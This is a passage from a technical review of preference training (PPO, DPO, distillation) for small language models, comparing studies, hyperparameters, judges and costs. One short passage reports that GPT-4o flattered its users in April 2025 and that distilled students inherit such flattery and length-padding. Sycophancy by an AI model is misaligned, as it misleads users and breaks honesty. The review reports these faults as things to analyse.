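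The effects of perplexity and size are hard to separate because the larger models in each family had lower perplexity on every kind of text. Comparing the two families helps a little. On stories, the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 and the 410-million-parameter Pythia started with similar perplexities (7.0 and 6.5), but only Pythia improved significantly, which suggests that size matters. On Wikipedia, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 improved while the slightly larger Pythia, which had a higher perplexity, got worse, which suggests that perplexity matters apart from size. Both comparisons are rough because the families divide text into tokens differently and each result comes from a single run.

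### A longer run with better labels

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that 250 steps of PPO may be too few to show its full benefit, and that human labels might work better than damaged text. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on about 130,000 answers, 16 times as many as Haque and colleagues used. They used the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's project but replaced the human labels with labels from a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, which they also used to evaluate the results.

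PPO worked best when the policy trained on answers it had just written. The win rate fell if the team made several updates before generating new answers, and with 64 updates per round of answers, PPO learned very little. A version of DPO that keeps generating new answers was less affected by the extra updates, especially in larger models. With that method, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy came close to its best result even with 64 updates per round, while the 410-million-parameter policy's results varied much more. A developer with a small policy should therefore generate new answers often, which small models can do quickly.

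Generating more summaries per prompt also helped. When the team sampled four summaries instead of two and trained on the best and worst, the gap between the scores of the two roughly doubled. Training then needed half as many steps to reach the same win rate, but the policy moved further from its starting point.

### Learning from interaction

Researchers who study how children learn language often train very small models. In the BabyLM Challenge, teams train models on up to 100 million words of text. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) describes a track for models that also learn from interaction. In one example system, a larger model corrects text written by the smallest GPT-2. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry in this track beat the models from the main track, and the organisers have since merged the two.

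This result may reflect the choice of tests more than the value of the feedback. Many of the challenge's tests measure grammar and general knowledge, and a single score for a whole story gives little information about either. In the experiment by Martins and colleagues, most BabyLM test scores barely changed while the stories improved. The largest gain, from 30.3% to 33.1%, was in keeping track of objects as a text describes changes to them, which a coherent story requires.

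Some rewards can also make a model worse. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a 135-million-parameter model on conversations between children and their caregivers. They then applied PPO with four automatic rewards. Rewarding the model for using the same words as a larger model's reply cut its object-tracking score from 30.7% to 16.2%. Rewarding it for high ratings from an AI judge raised the score to 36.0%. All four rewards made the model slightly worse at telling a child's real reply from a random one, while DPO made it better.

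Other methods combine feedback with examples. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) had a student model try to continue a text, then showed it a teacher model's version. Padovani and colleagues report that this helped the student learn words. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025), a small model gained little from a teacher's example replies alone and more from the teacher's preference feedback.

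Few studies of reinforcement learning in models this small use human judgements. Padovani and colleagues describe one exception, a 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues in which people annotated story continuations written by GPT-2. Reinforcement learning on these judgements did not improve the small models' scores on standard tests, but it made them better starting points for further fine-tuning.

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained a model with about 9 million parameters on what caregivers had said to children. They then used PPO with reward models that predicted how a caregiver would respond to a sentence. Programs labelled the caregivers' responses in recorded conversations. The feedback therefore came from people reacting to children, not to the model.

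Rewarding sentences that caregivers tend to answer using the same structure, as in "I eat" and "Mommy eats too", worked best. After 10 million words of pretraining, this reward raised the share of sentences that an automatic classifier judged grammatical by about 6 percentage points. Discouraging sentences that tend to prompt a reply such as "what?" raised that share by about 3 points. Rewarding sentences that tend to get a warm reply lowered it by about 3 points, and rewarding those that tend to get a reply on the same topic lowered it by about 6.

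None of these rewards reliably helped the model choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. A reward model trained directly on sentences from those grammar tests did help, so even a 9-million-parameter model can learn grammar through PPO if the reward is clear enough.

Caregivers' replies are a less direct signal, because people often stay on topic when they repeat a child's sentence with the mistake corrected. After training with the same-topic reward, the model wrote "he a lion". A caregiver might well answer "yes, he's a lion", and the reward would count that on-topic answer in favour of the mistake.

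## Direct preference training from 135 million to 14 billion parameters

Many developers of small models use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. DPO needs no reward model and generates no new answers during training, so it mostly avoids the failures that ruin PPO in very small models. PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that predicts rewards. DPO needs only the first two, and the trainer can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts.

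### What one comparison does to the model

For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β · m)

m = log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ]

As before, π is the policy and π_ref is the frozen copy from after SFT. The margin, m, is how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer minus how much it has raised that of the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the margin into a Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen answer wins, and β controls how strongly the margin affects that probability.

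Suppose that after SFT the model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, and that β is 0.1. The table shows the starting point and two places where training could end up:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First outcome | −38 | −41 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Second outcome | −45 | −48 | 8 | 0.37 |

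At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero for every pair. Each update raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a strength of β × (1 − σ(β · m)). This strength is 0.05 at the start, falls to 0.031 if the margin reaches 8, and rises to 0.069 if the margin moves the wrong way, to −8. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

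The two outcomes have the same loss, but in the second, both answers have become less likely. The chosen answer is about 150 times less likely than before training. The lost probability has to go to other text, and the comparison does not ensure that this text is good.

A smaller β allows larger changes. With β at 0.01, a margin of 8 lowers the loss only to 0.65, and it takes a margin of 80 to lower it to 0.37. The other important setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

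### Good settings depend on the size of the model

The most thorough study of these settings is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, by Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, first with SFT on about 1.9 million examples and then with DPO on 258,622 pairs. They tried between 10 and 18 combinations of learning rate and β at each size, or 70 in all. They evaluated the results with eleven tests. An AI judge compared chat answers in four of these, and a program marked the other seven, which covered subjects such as science, maths and common sense.

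These pairs come from Dolci Instruct DPO, a dataset the Allen Institute for AI built for its own models. People did not choose the better answer in each pair. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the dataset, Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger answer with a weaker one.

At 4 billion parameters, DPO raised the model's rating by 176 Elo points, which corresponds to beating the SFT model in 73% of comparisons. But the best and worst settings at this size were about 295 points apart, and the worst ones left the model below its SFT version. If the 176-point gain came from the best setting, the worst is roughly 120 points below SFT and would lose about two comparisons in three. A developer who tried only that setting would conclude that preference training harms a 4-billion-parameter model.

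The best settings also changed with size. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are in the same order, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other:

| Parameters | Best learning rate for chat | Early ranking against final ranking | One AI judge's ranking against the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 | −0.27 |
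| 1.7 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 14 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The two smallest models did best on the chat tests with learning rates 10 to 20 times as high as the best rates for the larger models. Several of these best rates lie at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may lie outside it. For the nine settings tested at every size, the chat rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters agreed fairly well, but settings that ranked high at those sizes tended to rank low at 4 billion and above. On all eleven tests together, the best of the nine for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model.

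Developers often copy settings from a published recipe for a larger model, so a small model may gain little from training because the steps were too small. Copied settings can also be unsuitable when the data changes. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced the pairs with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 had scored, the best shared setting stayed the same at 0.6 billion parameters. But at 8 and 14 billion, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other.

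Trying several settings is cheap for a small model. Ten runs at 0.6 billion parameters took 234 GPU-hours, or about $59 a run at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. A developer can often save most of that cost by stopping every run 30% of the way through and finishing only the promising ones, as the "early ranking" column shows.

The DPO loss on held-out pairs, the most obvious measure to check, is a poor guide to choosing settings. At 0.6 billion parameters, it was lowest for the setting that performed worst at chat. At the two smallest sizes, a better guide was the share of training pairs on which the model had a positive margin. For a fixed β, ranking the learning rates by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by results on the eleven tests. However, each comparison covered only a few learning rates, and the pattern disappeared in larger models.

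### Two judges that disagree about the smallest model

The last column of the table gives a reason for caution about the measurements. Mahadik and colleagues had two AI judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, grade the same answers with the same instructions. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the judges ranked the nine shared settings in nearly the same order. At 0.6 billion, the correlation between their rankings was −0.27, which could easily arise by chance between two unrelated rankings of only nine settings.

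The judges disagreed more on some tests than on others. At 0.6 billion parameters, their rankings correlated at 0.53 on Arena-Hard and −0.73 on the Elo ratings, where their top five settings had only one in common. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the answers from such a small model may be too similar for the judges to tell apart. Another possibility is that the answers all contain serious faults and the judges differ over which are worse.

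A developer might train ten versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, have one AI judge score them, and report the best. Some of that version's lead will come from luck or the judge's bias, so the reported gain will be too high. A second judge might rank the same version near the bottom. Luck or bias could also lead a developer to pick a mediocre version and report no gain when a better version existed. At this size, a difference of a few points in either direction from a single AI judge is very weak evidence.

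A large gain over SFT could still be real. Ranking nine similar models is harder than deciding whether any of them beats the SFT version, and two judges who disagree about the ranking might both prefer all nine to the SFT version. Each setting was also trained only once, so the random order of the data could explain part of the ranking at every size.

Automatic tests don't fully solve the problem. Ettinger and colleagues note that small base models can score no better than chance on some tests, and that differences between them are hard to distinguish from noise. Their remedies are to average over groups of similar tests, add examples to the noisy ones, and drop those that remain too noisy. These remedies take more computing, and Mahadik and colleagues already used more GPU-hours to evaluate the 0.6-billion-parameter models (410) than to train them with DPO.

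### The same pairs with a different loss

DPO gave far less consistent results for Najafi and Fyshe (2025) in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. They trained SmolLM2 models of 135 and 360 million parameters and Llama models of 1 and 8 billion. Most of the roughly 73,000 preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores determined the better answer, and the rest came from the public Orca set. Two AI judges compared each trained model with its own SFT version. The win rates are corrected for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

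Najafi and Fyshe also tested a loss of their own, MMPO. The table gives each method's best result from five passes through the data at each of three values of β:

| Parameters | Best win rate with DPO | Best win rate with MMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 16.3% | 68.1% |
| 360 million | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| 1 billion | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| 8 billion | 64.5% | 63.4% |

DPO made the 135-million-parameter model much worse at every setting, but it gave the 360-million-parameter model the best result in the table. It did almost nothing for the 1-billion-parameter model, where even the best of 15 versions reached only 51.5%. The results show no clear trend with size, which suggests that the settings matter more than the number of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter results are hard to compare with the others because only that model was trained with LoRA.

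Training for too long sharply lowered win rates. With β at 0.01, the 360-million-parameter model's win rate fell from 71.8% after one pass to 53.2% after five. With the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model's fell from about 45% to 11.8%. Najafi and Fyshe had tuned the settings by how often the model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on held-out pairs, and a β of 0.01 did best on this measure at every size. A model can get better at ranking two given answers while the answers it writes get worse, as in the second outcome of the worked example.

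MMPO's loss works only partly like DPO's, so the MMPO column is uncertain evidence that even a 135-million-parameter model can learn from preferences. One part of the loss widens the gap between the two answers, as DPO does. The other part raises the probability of both answers, giving most weight to the one with the higher score, and that score depends mainly on how probable the answer already is under the model. This part resembles ordinary SFT on the answers in the dataset.

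When Najafi and Fyshe removed the DPO-like part from MMPO in a 360-million-parameter model, the win rate rose slightly. Much of the gain may therefore come from imitating stronger models' answers, and little from the preference labels. Testing MMPO against SFT on the chosen answers alone would show how much the comparisons add.

The 360-million-parameter model had the largest DPO win rate, but its best DPO version averaged 35.0% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 36.5% for the best MMPO version.

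### Higher test scores at 1 and 1.7 billion parameters

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence of a benefit in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They trained eight models with DPO on each of five public datasets and scored them on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, maths and code. For six of the models, they started from SFT versions released by the models' makers. They report before-and-after scores for two popular small models, OLMo 2 1B and SmolLM2 1.7B.

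The table shows average scores for those six models. People rated the answers in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset. AI models supplied the labels in TuluDPO, which is much larger. UltraMix is a selection of about 190,000 pairs from all five datasets:

| Model | SFT | HelpSteer | TuluDPO | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 33.3 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 34.0 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
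| Instella, 3 billion | 43.5 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 46.6 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 45.0 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Apertus, 8 billion | 44.9 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 49.6 |

The two OLMo 2 models give the fairest comparison of sizes because they belong to the same family. The 1-billion-parameter model gained more than the 7-billion-parameter model from every dataset, including 4.3 points versus 3.2 with TuluDPO. This fits the pattern in reinforcement learning, where larger policies often gained less because they had less room to improve.

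About 70% of the small model's gain came from four of the 14 tests. Its score rose by 13 points on school maths problems, by 12 on following precise instructions, and by 8 to 10 on two programming tests. It rose by only about a point on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so DPO apparently made the model better at using what it had already learned.

SmolLM2 gained only 1.3 points from TuluDPO. On one of the programming tests, it solved two of the 164 problems before training and three afterwards. Making one given answer more likely than another won't do much for a model that almost never writes working code.

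Training on TuluDPO caused no alignment tax in the two small models. Neither model's score fell on any of the 14 tests, whereas Bai and colleagues' small models lost accuracy after reinforcement learning on human comparisons. The two results are compatible because the training data differed. TuluDPO contains many maths and coding problems, so it trains some of the skills the tests measure, whereas Bai's data consisted of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness.

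Djuhera and colleagues used the same training settings throughout to compare the datasets fairly. Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that using the same settings can make such a comparison unfair, because the best settings depend on both the model and the data. SmolLM2 might have gained as much as OLMo 2 with a different learning rate.

### How much human labels add

Human labels look like a poor choice on these averages. HelpSteer raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 1.7 points, less than half the gain from TuluDPO, and lowered SmolLM2's by 0.4. Most of SmolLM2's loss came from instruction following, where its score fell by 5 points.

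But the datasets differ in more than who labelled them. HelpSteer has far fewer pairs, and an AI judge rated 35% of its prompts as average or poor. Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with a separate reward model and found that the two answers in a HelpSteer pair often had similar scores. When DPO trains on such near ties, one pair may reverse the changes made by another. Wrong labels have the same effect, and the reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels in each of HelpSteer, TuluDPO and UltraFeedback.

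The tests may also fail to measure what the models learn from the human labels. People rated HelpSteer's answers for qualities such as helpfulness, while most of the 14 tests check for a correct choice, number or program. Contractors preferred InstructGPT even though its scores on some tests of this kind had fallen, but nobody asked people whether they preferred the models trained on HelpSteer.

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M, a Meta model with 350 million parameters, directly on the human comparisons from Bai and colleagues' project. A reward model scored each version's answers to 50 ordinary prompts and 50 that mentioned killing, murder or rape. It rated 28 of the 50 ordinary answers as helpful after SFT and 33 after SFT and DPO. Harmless answers to the other prompts fell from 24 to 22, although Pant's abstract describes the combined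 method as best on every measure.

A change of five answers in 50 could easily be chance. The scoring method also favours DPO, because the reward model was trained on the same collection of human comparisons. Pant set the thresholds for "helpful" and "harmless" after looking at samples of the scores. The results are compatible with either a useful gain in helpfulness at 350 million parameters or no gain.

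Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, conclude that DPO adds little at this scale, but they did not use human preferences. They trained the smallest GPT-2 to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, with the correct verdict as the chosen answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, and adding DPO raised this to 90.05%, a difference of about 73 of 40,430 question pairs. Each result comes from a single run.

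This result is unsurprising because, when there are only two possible answers, learning that "yes" is better than "no" is the same as learning that the answer is "yes", which the model has already learned from SFT. Starting DPO from the original GPT-2, without SFT, gave 89.46%. Other choices had larger effects. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter added about 2 points after SFT, and using ten times as much data added almost 5.

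Feng and Yang's second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. In each training pair, the original was the chosen answer and a continuation by the model was the rejected one. DPO raised the overlap with Shakespeare's text by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the score varied when the same model wrote its continuations again. The model had little data to learn from, with at most 325 pairs from fewer than 100 poems. The loss Feng and Yang give also leaves out the reference model, so their results may not carry over to standard DPO.

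The best evidence that human comparisons help a small model through DPO comes from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which improved on both summaries and dialogue. Below that size, the studies with clear gains used AI labels, and the studies with human labels were too small or too indirect to show whether those labels help. The preferred answers in the AI-labelled sets often come from much larger models, so a small model can improve by imitating them even if it learns little from the labels themselves.

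A direct test would train one small model twice on the same pairs of answers, once with human labels and once with AI labels, and then ask people which version they prefer. About 800 human judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. At the everyday rate of $4.17 each, they would cost about $3,300, less than 2% of the price of 50,000 human comparisons for training.

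## Passing a large model's preferences to a small one

A developer can also train a small model on preferences without collecting human labels for it. The developer spends its labelling budget on a large model, trains that model with RLHF or DPO, and then trains the small model to imitate it. This is called distillation, and the large model is the teacher and the small one the student. The human comparisons influence the student only through the teacher.

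A student can imitate the teacher's written answers, which amounts to SFT with a model in place of the human writers. It can also imitate the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student can learn all of these probabilities instead of only the token the teacher picked. Google's Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so using the full list takes a lot of memory and computation. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reduces this work by training the student on a sample of 256 tokens at each position.

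### A signal for every word

*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) proposes two ways to pass on preferences through probabilities. Both begin with a teacher that has had preference training. In the simpler one, the student minimises

L_SFT + α · [ KL(π_T ‖ π_S) on chosen answers + KL(π_T ‖ π_S) on rejected answers ]

Here π_T is the aligned teacher and π_S is the student. L_SFT is the ordinary loss for imitating the chosen answer. The two KL terms measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each token, and α sets their weight.

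When the student trains on a rejected answer, it learns the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words at each point, rather than learning to reproduce the answer. For example, if a bad reply to a medical question begins "Take two", an aligned teacher probably gives "Take" a low probability and gives a higher one to words that begin a question about the patient's other medicines, and the student learns to do the same.

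Most of what the student copies this way is ordinary grammar and vocabulary, and nothing marks the part that came from human preferences. The advantage-guided method isolates that part by comparing the teacher with a copy of itself from before preference training, π_0:

A(w) = β · log[ π_T(w | text so far) / π_0(w | text so far) ]

This is DPO's reward formula, applied to one word (strictly, one token) instead of a whole answer. A positive advantage, A(w), means that preference training made the word more likely.

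The table shows an invented example with three possible next words and β set to 1:

| Next word | Teacher before | Teacher after | Advantage | Student now | Student later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take" | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "First" | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "Maybe" | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Weighted by the student's own probabilities, the average advantage is −0.33 now and +0.18 later. Training pushes this average up at every position in an answer that the student has written. The full loss is

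−log π_S(y_c | x) − γ · Σ_t Σ_w π_S(w | text so far) · A(w)

The first term is SFT on the chosen answer y_c. The second, weighted by γ, sums the average advantage over all positions t. A reward model gives a 200-token answer one score, whereas this method gives the student a signal at all 200 positions, for both the words it wrote and words it didn't.

The SFT term is essential because an advantage measures how much preference training changed a word's probability, not how good the word is. Suppose the teacher's probability for some strange word rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. Its advantage would be 2.3, more than three times that of "First", although the teacher would still almost never use it. If the student were trained on the second term alone, it would maximize its objective by putting all its probability on the strange word.

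The team tested student models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and its methods did better than DPO on the same models. A developer can also combine the two methods, starting with the simpler one. However, the results come from GPT-4 and standard tests, so they don't show that people prefer the distilled models. Some of the lead over DPO may also come from information in the teacher model that a small model can't learn from a set of comparisons.

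### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Alibaba used distillation for the smaller models in its Qwen3 family, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Only the two flagships, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through all four stages of training after pretraining. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Its rewards came from rules, from an AI judge with a reference answer, or, for open-ended requests, from a reward model trained on human preferences.

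The other six models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned from the flagships in two steps. They first imitated the flagships' answers. Then each of the six generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities at each token towards those of a flagship.

The Qwen team compared the second step with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model, starting both from the same checkpoint:

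| Test | Starting point | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths competition, AIME 2024 (%) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| Maths competition, AIME 2025 (%) | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench (%) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPU-hours used | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, reinforcement learning cost about $44,800 and distillation $4,500. Neither figure includes the cost of training the teacher.

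Distillation could also teach the student to solve problems it never solved before, which reinforcement learning struggles to do. The Qwen team measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged on both competitions, while distillation raised it by about 3 percentage points. But each competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was one problem in each.

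The experiment used only maths and programming prompts, so its evidence is about skills with checkable answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, compares distillation with RLHF on tasks closer to human preferences. On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, 52 steps of distillation raised a model's score from 71.5 to 85.5, while RLHF reached 80.7 after 160 steps. On creative writing, both methods scored about 71. The model was already solving about 90% of AIME 2025 problems, so it was far more capable than a model with 1 billion parameters.

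### What makers of small models do now

NVIDIA still added RLHF after distillation, to improve creative writing and other work that a program can't check. Google does something similar with its much smaller Gemma 3 models, which start at 1 billion parameters. They learn from a teacher's probabilities during pretraining, then from a large instruction-tuned teacher, and finally through reinforcement learning. The rewards in this last stage include scores from reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and the correct answers to maths problems.

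*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for the newer family and adds a reasoning mode. The smallest Gemma 4 model has 2.3 billion effective parameters, or about 5 billion including its large embedding tables. It roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on standard tests. Google reports human ratings only for the two largest Gemma 4 models, so the report doesn't show how much people like the smallest.

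Liquid AI also trains on preferences after distillation. According to *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), its models for phones and laptops, including one with 2.6 billion parameters, learn from a teacher's probabilities. Liquid AI then applies SFT, optimises for preferences with a method that corrects for answer length, and merges several trained versions. Alibaba describes no preference training after distillation for its small Qwen3 models.

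Some distillation passes on no preferences. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral removed parts of a larger model and trained what was left to match the original's probabilities, repeating this to get successively smaller models. The teacher was a base model that had not yet been trained on preferences, so the smaller models had to learn them in later training.

Small models can also be trained directly. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, whose chat version was trained with SFT and then DPO. Distillation can replace the SFT step. In *DistiLLM-2* (2025), students that learned from a teacher before DPO ended up better aligned than students that had ordinary SFT first.

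### One label set for five models

The doctors' comparisons in the earlier illustration cost $3 million. If a developer uses them for one small model, the developer has to recover the whole sum from that model. If the developer trains a large model on them and distils it into four smaller ones, the labels cost $600,000 per model. The distillation adds about $18,000 in total, at Alibaba's figure of 1,800 GPU-hours per student. Buying a separate set of comparisons for each of the five sizes would cost $15 million.

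The last figure exaggerates the benefit of distillation, because a developer could train all five sizes directly on one set of comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues did with three sizes. The labels would then cost $600,000 per model with or without distillation. If direct training took as much computing as Alibaba's reinforcement learning, distilling the four students would save about $161,000, or 5% of the price of the labels. If the direct training used DPO, which needs much less computing, distillation might save nothing.

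Distillation saves more when the labels go out of date. A developer that wants on-policy data for every size must have people judge answers from all five models. With distillation, it can collect new comparisons on the teacher's answers alone and then update the students. If each round needs 5,000 new comparisons per model at the doctors' rate, distillation cuts the labeling cost from $1.5 million to $300,000 a round.

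A small developer gains most by using a teacher model that another company has already trained, because the developer then pays nothing for labels. But that teacher can pass on only the preferences its maker collected. If a hospital wants a small model to reflect its doctors' judgement, somebody still has to pay those doctors to provide labels.

The developer also needs permission, because a model's licence or a paid service's terms may forbid using the model's outputs to train other models. Licences differ even among models that anyone can download. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, lists Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 under their makers' custom licences. Google has since released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. A developer should read a custom licence before generating any training data, because a teacher's influence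 is hard to remove from a finished student.

### What a small student fails to copy

The Qwen3 models show how much of a teacher's behaviour survives at each size. These scores are for answers without written reasoning:

| Parameters | Arena-Hard | Creative writing | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6.5 | 28.4 | 54.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 36.9 | 43.6 | 68.2 |
| 4 billion | 66.2 | 53.6 | 81.2 |
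| 8 billion | 79.6 | 64.5 | 83.0 |
| 14 billion | 86.3 | 73.1 | 84.8 |
| 32 billion (a teacher) | 92.8 | 78.3 | 83.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter student follows precise instructions almost as well as the 32-billion-parameter teacher, but it is far behind on Arena-Hard and creative writing. The smallest student is far behind on everything. Some of the gap comes from the students' lack of knowledge, since many Arena-Hard prompts are technical.

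More training doesn't necessarily close such a gap. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a 4-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA made by removing half the layers of a Llama model and distilling the original into the rest. After 94 billion tokens of distillation, the smaller model kept about 49% of the original's score on school maths problems and 34% on a programming test. The paper warns that this is not a controlled comparison. Removing half the layers also does damage that an intact small model doesn't have.

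When Google's Gemma 3 team trained the same student with a small teacher and with a large one, the small teacher gave better results in short training runs and the large teacher did better in long ones. The team measured how well the student predicted text, not how well people liked its answers, but a developer with limited computing power should probably still try a medium-sized teacher as well as a large one.

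A student also copies the teacher's faults. If the teacher has learned to pad its answers because its reward model favoured length, the student will learn to pad too. A model distilled from GPT-4o in the last week of April 2025, when GPT-4o was flattering its users, would probably have learned to flatter. The advantage-guided method could make this worse because it singles out whatever preference training changed, including any bad habits.

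Alignment training may also make the teacher less capable before the student learns from it, an effect called the alignment tax. Over the last two stages of training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's scores in reasoning mode fell from 83.8% to 81.4% on AIME 2024 and from 68.4% to 65.7% on LiveCodeBench. The Qwen team accepted the loss in return for a more versatile model.

### Feedback on the student's own answers

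A more basic objection to relying on a teacher is that imitation can train a small model to invent facts. When a large model gives correct drug doses without hedging, a small model that imitates it learns to give doses without hedging too, including doses it hasn't learned. A doctor comparing the small model's answers would mark down the invented doses, but comparisons of the teacher's answers may not include any.

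Training on text that the student wrote partly fixes this. When the student writes a wrong dose, the teacher gives that number a low probability, and the student learns to avoid it. But the teacher's probabilities depend on everything the student has written so far. If the student has repeated the same phrase five times, the teacher may well give a sixth repetition a high probability, which would not teach the student to stop.

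Current practice gives the objection some support, since Google, NVIDIA and Liquid AI all add preference training after distillation. The Qwen report's comparisons may support it too. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 52.8 on creative writing, against 43.6 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, although it did far worse on knowledge tests. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also led on creative writing, with 82.0 against 78.3 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which did have that kind of training, so the cause may be something else in how Google trains its models. On Arena-Hard, the small Qwen3 scored 36.9 and the small Gemma 3 scored 17.8.

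In Bai and colleagues' project, a reward model trained on human comparisons of a large model's answers also improved much smaller policies. A developer may therefore not need to buy training labels for each small model.

There is a stronger case for using people to check the student. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 800 comparisons, which at the doctors' rate cost $48,000 per student, or $192,000 for all four. The total is 6% of the price of the original label set. If the doctors keep finding invented doses, the developer can buy comparisons that test only for that error.
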